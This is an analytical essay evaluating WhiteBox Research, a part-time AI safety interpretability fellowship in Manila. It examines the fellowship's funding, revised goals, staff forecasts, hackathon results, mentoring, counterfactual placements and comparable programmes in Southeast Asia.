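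Araujo decided to fund WhiteBox largely to learn whether there were easy gains to find outside the hubs. He thought the community hadn't experimented enough there, and that the information alone would be worth the money. He was more hopeful because he had spent a year and a half looking for talent in Brazil through Condor Camp, a project for university students, though he didn't give any results from it in his comment. He had a small test in mind, and hoped other donors would add at least $23,000 to his $12,000, just enough for WhiteBox's minimum six-month budget of $34,700.

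An experiment like this can be worth funding even if it will probably fail, as long as success would change what funders do next. But funders can't learn much about *p* from thirteen people. If the true rate were 10%, a cohort that size would produce no additional researchers about a quarter of the time, and at 5%, about half the time. So even complete failure would have left funders unsure whether Manila was a bad place to look or WhiteBox had been unlucky. They could learn more from one cohort about practical matters, such as whether a new group could recruit good people and find mentors for them, and WhiteBox did both.

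### The region in 2026

Southeast Asia probably did have "barely any" training in 2024, but that description is less accurate now, mainly because of Singapore. The Singapore AI Safety Hub advertised its first research fellowship for 21 September to 4 December 2026, offering S$5,000 a month, housing, travel, weekly mentoring and up to US$30,000 of computing per project. The mentors come from universities such as Oxford, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore, and from research groups including FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit that has chosen Singapore for its first international office.

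None of this replaces what WhiteBox did, because SASH asks for a record of strong technical work and full-time residence. The gap for beginners may be about the same as before. But SASH is trying something close to WhiteBox's abandoned idea of getting researchers to move to Southeast Asia. It is doing this in Singapore, one of the region's most expensive cities, and offers researchers mentors and money instead of low rents. Tan's old forum post had already listed Singapore, along with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, as a place with AI safety organisations.

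In Manila, AI Safety Diliman makes a different case for working locally. The Philippines imports AI systems and can't control how foreign companies train them, but it has to live with biased hiring software, election deepfakes and content moderation that misses the local context. When Tan asked in his forum post whether Filipinos should go into AI policy, Ryan Carey, a commenter, doubted that it mattered much in a country with so little AI research. AI Safety Diliman thinks that importing the technology is reason enough for local work.

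AI Safety Diliman's first governance cohort chose subjects relevant to the Philippines. Manila Bulletin describes one project on how language models answer questions about the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte, and another that brings together outsourcing workers to discuss how AI is changing their targets and how their employers monitor them. A third is about how countries that mostly consume AI can turn safety principles into enforceable law. Being in Manila is itself an advantage for this kind of work, as it never was for studying GPT-2. The money still comes from elsewhere. Kairos, a nonprofit that builds up the AI safety field, supports the group, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is its fiscal sponsor.

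## The path from the fellowship into research posts

People in AI safety often call the route into the field a pipeline, a series of programmes that each prepare people for the next. WhiteBox Research wanted to be an early stage of it. Fellows would finish in Manila, move on to a programme such as MATS or Apart Lab, and eventually find a job or a grant. At Apart Lab, the hackathon organiser Apart Research helps strong teams continue their work. By 2024, one of WhiteBox's three goals for fellows was counterfactual placements, meaning posts or fellowships they wouldn't have got without its training.

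### When a placement counts

A fellow's acceptance into a programme like MATS doesn't show how much WhiteBox contributed. Suppose the informatics medallist from the first cohort had got into MATS a few months after the fellowship. Someone that able might have got in anyway. If the fellowship raised the medallist's chances from 30% to 50%, WhiteBox would need five such fellows to add one researcher, on average. But without WhiteBox, the medallist might never have thought of applying. The average fellow was neutral about a career in safety research beforehand, and for someone like that the chance without WhiteBox may have been close to zero. WhiteBox would then deserve nearly all the credit.

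Asking the medallist would help a little, but people aren't very good at judging what they would otherwise have done, and a happy graduate may give the fellowship too much credit. If someone would have entered the field a year later anyway, the fellowship adds a year of work rather than a whole career. MATS also has a limited number of places, so a fellow who takes one displaces another applicant, and the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute.

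WhiteBox had a rough comparison group in the 40 applicants it turned down, some of whom knew more machine learning than the people it accepted. It invited them to its online community. If many of them had entered safety research on their own, that would have suggested the fellows could have too. WhiteBox doesn't mention any attempt to find out in its Manifund updates.

### How the goals changed

WhiteBox set its goals three times in about a year.

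| | 2023 proposal | Spring 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | At least third place in an interpretability hackathon | No goal | No goal |
| Research | A decisive solution to one open problem, then more at a regular pace; three to five blog posts, with endorsement from other researchers | Solutions or substantial progress on "a handful" of problems by the end of September | The same for at least four problems |
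| Placements | At least three people able to do serious interpretability research | One counterfactual place in a full-time safety research fellowship by the end of 2024 | One counterfactual place in any safety research fellowship, role or grant of at least half time by the end of 2024 |
| Continued work | No goal | Four fellows spending 10 hours a week on safety training or interpretability projects by the end of 2024 | The same |

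Most of these changes made the goals easier to reach, but the first change to the placement goal also made it easier to check. In 2023 WhiteBox Research would have counted anyone who became a MATS fellow or reached "a certain bar of research quality", which it didn't specify. By the following spring, a fellow counted only if an outside programme accepted them and WhiteBox believed this wouldn't have happened otherwise. The target also fell from three people to one.

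The July version was less strict. It now counted half-time work, jobs, grants, and fellowships that didn't require participants to publish anything. WhiteBox Research acknowledged that some programmes are more valuable and harder to enter than others, and said it would ideally get someone into one as prestigious as MATS. It kept the half-time minimum to count only people putting in serious time.

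The revised research goal covered more problems but lowered the standard from a decisive solution to a write-up as rigorous as the one on GPT-2's "an" neuron. It also dropped the endorsements, which had been the only outside check on the quality of the research.

Lower goals were probably right for a group of near-beginners. Producing three serious researchers within nine months was a lot to expect from a team that had never run such a programme. But donors had backed that target, and the new plan was to place only one researcher.

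### The forecasts

In July 2024 WhiteBox also published estimates of its chances of success. Its three staff members each estimated the probability of meeting each goal, and the team took the simple average. Averaging is reasonable, but it hides disagreement. An average of 54% could come from three estimates close to 54%, or from estimates of 20%, 52% and 90%.

The goals for January to May 2025 added to those for 2024, and the team estimated the chance of meeting each one assuming fellows had already met the matching 2024 goal. Multiplying the two estimates gives the chance of meeting both.

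| Goal | 2024 | Early 2025, if the 2024 goal was met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems solved or substantially advanced | Four: 54% | Eight more: 55% | 30% |
| Counterfactual placements | One: 75% | Two more: 65% | 49% |
| Fellows working 10 hours a week | Four: 79% | Four more: 89% | 70% |

So the staff thought it about as likely as not that they would place three people by May 2025, counting both cohorts.

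The 54% was low because only six fellows were working on open problems, each alone, and at least four had to succeed. If all six had the same chance and their results were independent, each needed about a 60% chance of success to give a 54% chance that at least four would succeed. A 60% chance is fairly optimistic for people doing their first research project in their spare time.

The team first forecast a 52% chance of placing at least one fellow. They raised it to 75% after Apart invited five fellows to join Apart Lab, probably in October or November. The chance of placing nobody fell from 48% to 25%. If the invitations were independent of the fellows' other applications, the new forecast implies only about an even chance that at least one of the five would take up a place at half time or more and that the placement would count as counterfactual.

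All the forecasts assumed full funding for the second cohort, but according to Tan, the Long-Term Future Fund's grant that September covered the lower of the two budgets. Scoring the 2024 forecasts still seems reasonable, even though a strict reading would rule out scoring any of them, because the 2024 goals depended mostly on people WhiteBox had already trained. The funding assumption matters more for 2025, when a smaller staff had to run a new cohort and help earlier fellows with applications.

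The delay to the second cohort also affected the 2025 goals. The team had expected the cohort to finish in March, which would have left two months for applications. Instead the fellows presented their projects in June, after the deadline for placing them. But the delay made the goal of 10 hours a week easier to meet, because the fellowship itself required that much. Four second-cohort fellows could have met the goal in May just by keeping up with the programme, unless WhiteBox excluded those hours.

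### What the first cohort achieved

The early results were good, especially in hackathons. In late May 2024, two weeks after the Trials ended, four fellows came third in Apart's AI Security Evaluation Hackathon and won $300. Their project, "Say No to Mass Destruction", tested how reliably language models refuse to answer dangerous questions. Reynoso advised them. The placing matched WhiteBox's 2023 goal, but that goal was for an interpretability competition.

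Earlier that month, a team of three had won Apart's AI and Democracy Hackathon and $1,000 with "Beyond Refusal", a project on removing hazardous material from open-source models. WhiteBox described the project as related to interpretability. Only one of the three, Ivan Enclonar, was a fellow. Reynoso was on the staff, and Lexley Villasis was neither. The win is therefore weaker evidence about the training than the third-place finish, where all four team members were fellows.

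The five invitations to Apart Lab went to Enclonar and the four fellows from the other team. Apart Research's *About* lists more than 8,700 hackathon participants to date and more than 100 researchers in its fellowship, so few people get that far. It is impressive that five of 13 near-beginners received invitations, but WhiteBox's contribution is harder to judge. Apart's hackathons are open to anyone, and a bright student could have entered without attending classes every Saturday. But the fellows met their teammates and their adviser through WhiteBox, and many of them might never have heard of the hackathons otherwise.

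WhiteBox also reported that fellows would recommend the Trials to others, with an average score of 9.5 out of 10. The Trials' net promoter score, the percentage of people answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below, was +89. Ten of the 13 fellows responded, but a net score from ten answers would have to be a multiple of ten, so the team may have left one out. The missing responses matter more, because three fellows didn't continue to the Proving Ground. If those three were the ones who didn't respond, the survey missed the people most likely to have been disappointed. Fellows could also have enjoyed the course very much without going on to become researchers.

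For the research phase, WhiteBox hoped at least seven of the ten remaining fellows would finish. It didn't report on Manifund how many did.

### Finding mentors

Yadav and Araujo both worried in 2023 that the programme would fall short at this stage. Yadav wanted more mentors, and more experienced ones, who could spot problems early and stop trainees from pursuing poor strategies. Araujo expected that finding such mentors would be the project's main challenge. The founders had written to the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, but at least Nanda hadn't replied when Araujo made the grant.

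The founders were confident about the training phase, partly because Urzo had taught classes of more than 40 people, but they wanted help with the research phase until they could do all the advising themselves. In their first plan, an adviser would guide Urzo and Tahimic, who would then guide the trainees. The weakness of this plan was that the adviser would hear about projects second-hand and could easily miss mistakes that Urzo and Tahimic hadn't noticed.

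WhiteBox replaced this plan with outside mentors who worked directly with fellows, which was a better answer to Yadav than the original reply. In the spring of 2024, the team was still looking for two to four more mentors for a phase that began in June. It offered them help in return, such as having fellows fix small problems in a mentor's existing software. It eventually found Chaudhary, Neo and Ng.

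Three mentors wasn't many for ten fellows. At one or two fellows each, they would have covered six at most, though WhiteBox allowed mentors to take more, and two fellows were interning on an Apart project. The planned weekly call of 45 minutes adds up to just under ten hours over the thirteen weeks, about half the time Nanda offers each pair of researchers in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, which is an hour and a half a week for twelve weeks, or 18 hours. Nanda's pairs also have more experience than WhiteBox's fellows, work full-time and have already come through a five-week selection stage.

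### What happened afterwards

Tan closed WhiteBox's two Manifund grants with final reports on how the team spent the money. For results, he linked to a Google document with a retrospective on the first cohort and some early news of the second. The reports themselves don't give the numbers of open problems solved, fellows placed, or fellows still working 10 hours a week.

WhiteBox had also set up questions about the 2024 goals on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Tan's final reports don't give the results. A "yes" on the placement question would still have needed some explanation, because the creator of a Manifold question normally decides the answer, and someone would have had to judge whether the placement would have happened without WhiteBox.

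When Tan later encouraged funders to support Apart, he mentioned that some WhiteBox fellows had taken part in its hackathons, but not that any had joined Apart Lab. This is only weak evidence that none joined, because he was writing a short endorsement and had no particular reason to list everything.

The second cohort's public result is the ten projects at the Demo Day. WhiteBox had wanted at least 12 people to complete the Trials and ten to complete the research phase. The ten projects could have come from ten people working alone, but some may have worked in pairs, as in the first cohort. WhiteBox announced no placements from this group on Manifund.

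The clearest later career in research belongs to a staff member, Reynoso. According to the speaker notes for *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, Reynoso worked on interpretability methods for large language models as a research fellow at Pivotal Research. WhiteBox wanted its fellows to go on to places like Pivotal, which describes its fellowship as nine weeks of in-person research in London, with about 25 participants and an outside mentor for each.

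Reynoso had graduated with the highest honours and was already a machine learning engineer, so, as with the medallist, it is hard to tell how much WhiteBox contributed to his path. But in 2024 he credited his WhiteBox jobs with his move towards safety research. He was hardly neutral, since he worked for WhiteBox and was donating to it, but nobody else is in a better position to know. His case supports Araujo's hope that the staff would learn by running the programme. It doesn't show that the fellowship worked for its fellows, and an organisation can hire only a few people this way.

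Villasis, who won the hackathon with Reynoso and Enclonar, now leads AI Safety Diliman and has done research with AI Safety Camp. She had another route into the field as outreach director of Condor Global SEA, a camp in Singapore for talented Southeast Asians. She isn't a WhiteBox graduate, but the hackathon suggests that WhiteBox helped bring together people in Manila who were already interested in the field.

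### Other ways in

Someone in Manila can also try to get into research without a local programme. The first stage of Nanda's MATS stream in 2025 was paid and online, though he warned applicants to expect unstructured, self-driven learning. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, people of all backgrounds and levels of experience were welcome, and previous participants included undergraduates. *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes an Impact Academy programme that fully funds three to six months of research for exceptional people in science and engineering anywhere in the world. The fellowship's partners include FAR.AI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

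These programmes give WhiteBox's graduates somewhere to go, which its theory of change required. They also make it more likely that the very best fellows would have got in without WhiteBox, since Impact Academy is looking for people like olympiad medallists. The fellowship could make the most difference for people one level below, who were able enough to do research but wouldn't have passed a 12-hour research task without some training. WhiteBox may have aimed a little too high to reach them by emphasising exceptional potential in its selection.

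The closest programme with published placement figures is TARA, also a Saturday course. TARA reports that nine of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025 got a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. At the same rate, about eight of WhiteBox's first 13 fellows would have done so. WhiteBox aimed for one placement by the end of 2024 and three by May 2025, including the second cohort.

The two measures are different, though. TARA's figure includes people who might have found a place anyway, and has no stated minimum number of hours. It also allows a full year, whereas WhiteBox's first goal fell due four months after the cohort finished. TARA's figure leaves out graduates it didn't track, who may have been less successful. With only 15 people, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. Even the low end is encouraging for part-time courses outside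 the hubs, and suggests that WhiteBox's caution about placements came more from its choice of beginners or its stricter definition than from the Saturday format.

WhiteBox planned to keep helping people after the fellowship ended. It rented an office until May 2025 where fellows from either cohort could work, and promised to support their further study and applications. This was sensible, because it expected even its best fellows to need three or four months to find their next programme. Graduates who wanted to stay in the region had few places to apply. SASH in Singapore has since become an option, but its first fellowship began only in September 2026.

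### The third round

In the spring of 2024, WhiteBox expected the full-time, region-wide round it planned for June 2025 to last one or two months, but by July it was considering a bootcamp of two to four weeks. Even four full-time weeks would have provided only about 160 hours of training, compared with the 240 or more that the existing fellowship required. Participants would then have gone home to cities with no WhiteBox office and perhaps nobody else working on interpretability, so they would have needed even more help than the Manila fellows to get research posts.

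The plan depended on the success of both the fundraising and the fellowship. The second cohort's budget ran only until April 2025 and the office lease until May, and the Demo Day was held in the month when the new round was supposed to start. It is unclear whether the third round took place. Tan wrote his final reports on Manifund while the second cohort was still running, so they don't show whether it did. According to the speaker notes for *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, Reynoso also mentored WhiteBox fellows elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region, which suggests some activity beyond the two Manila cohorts, but the notes give no dates. TARA's second round of 2026, with twelve possible cities from Auckland to Delhi, comes closest to what WhiteBox had in mind.
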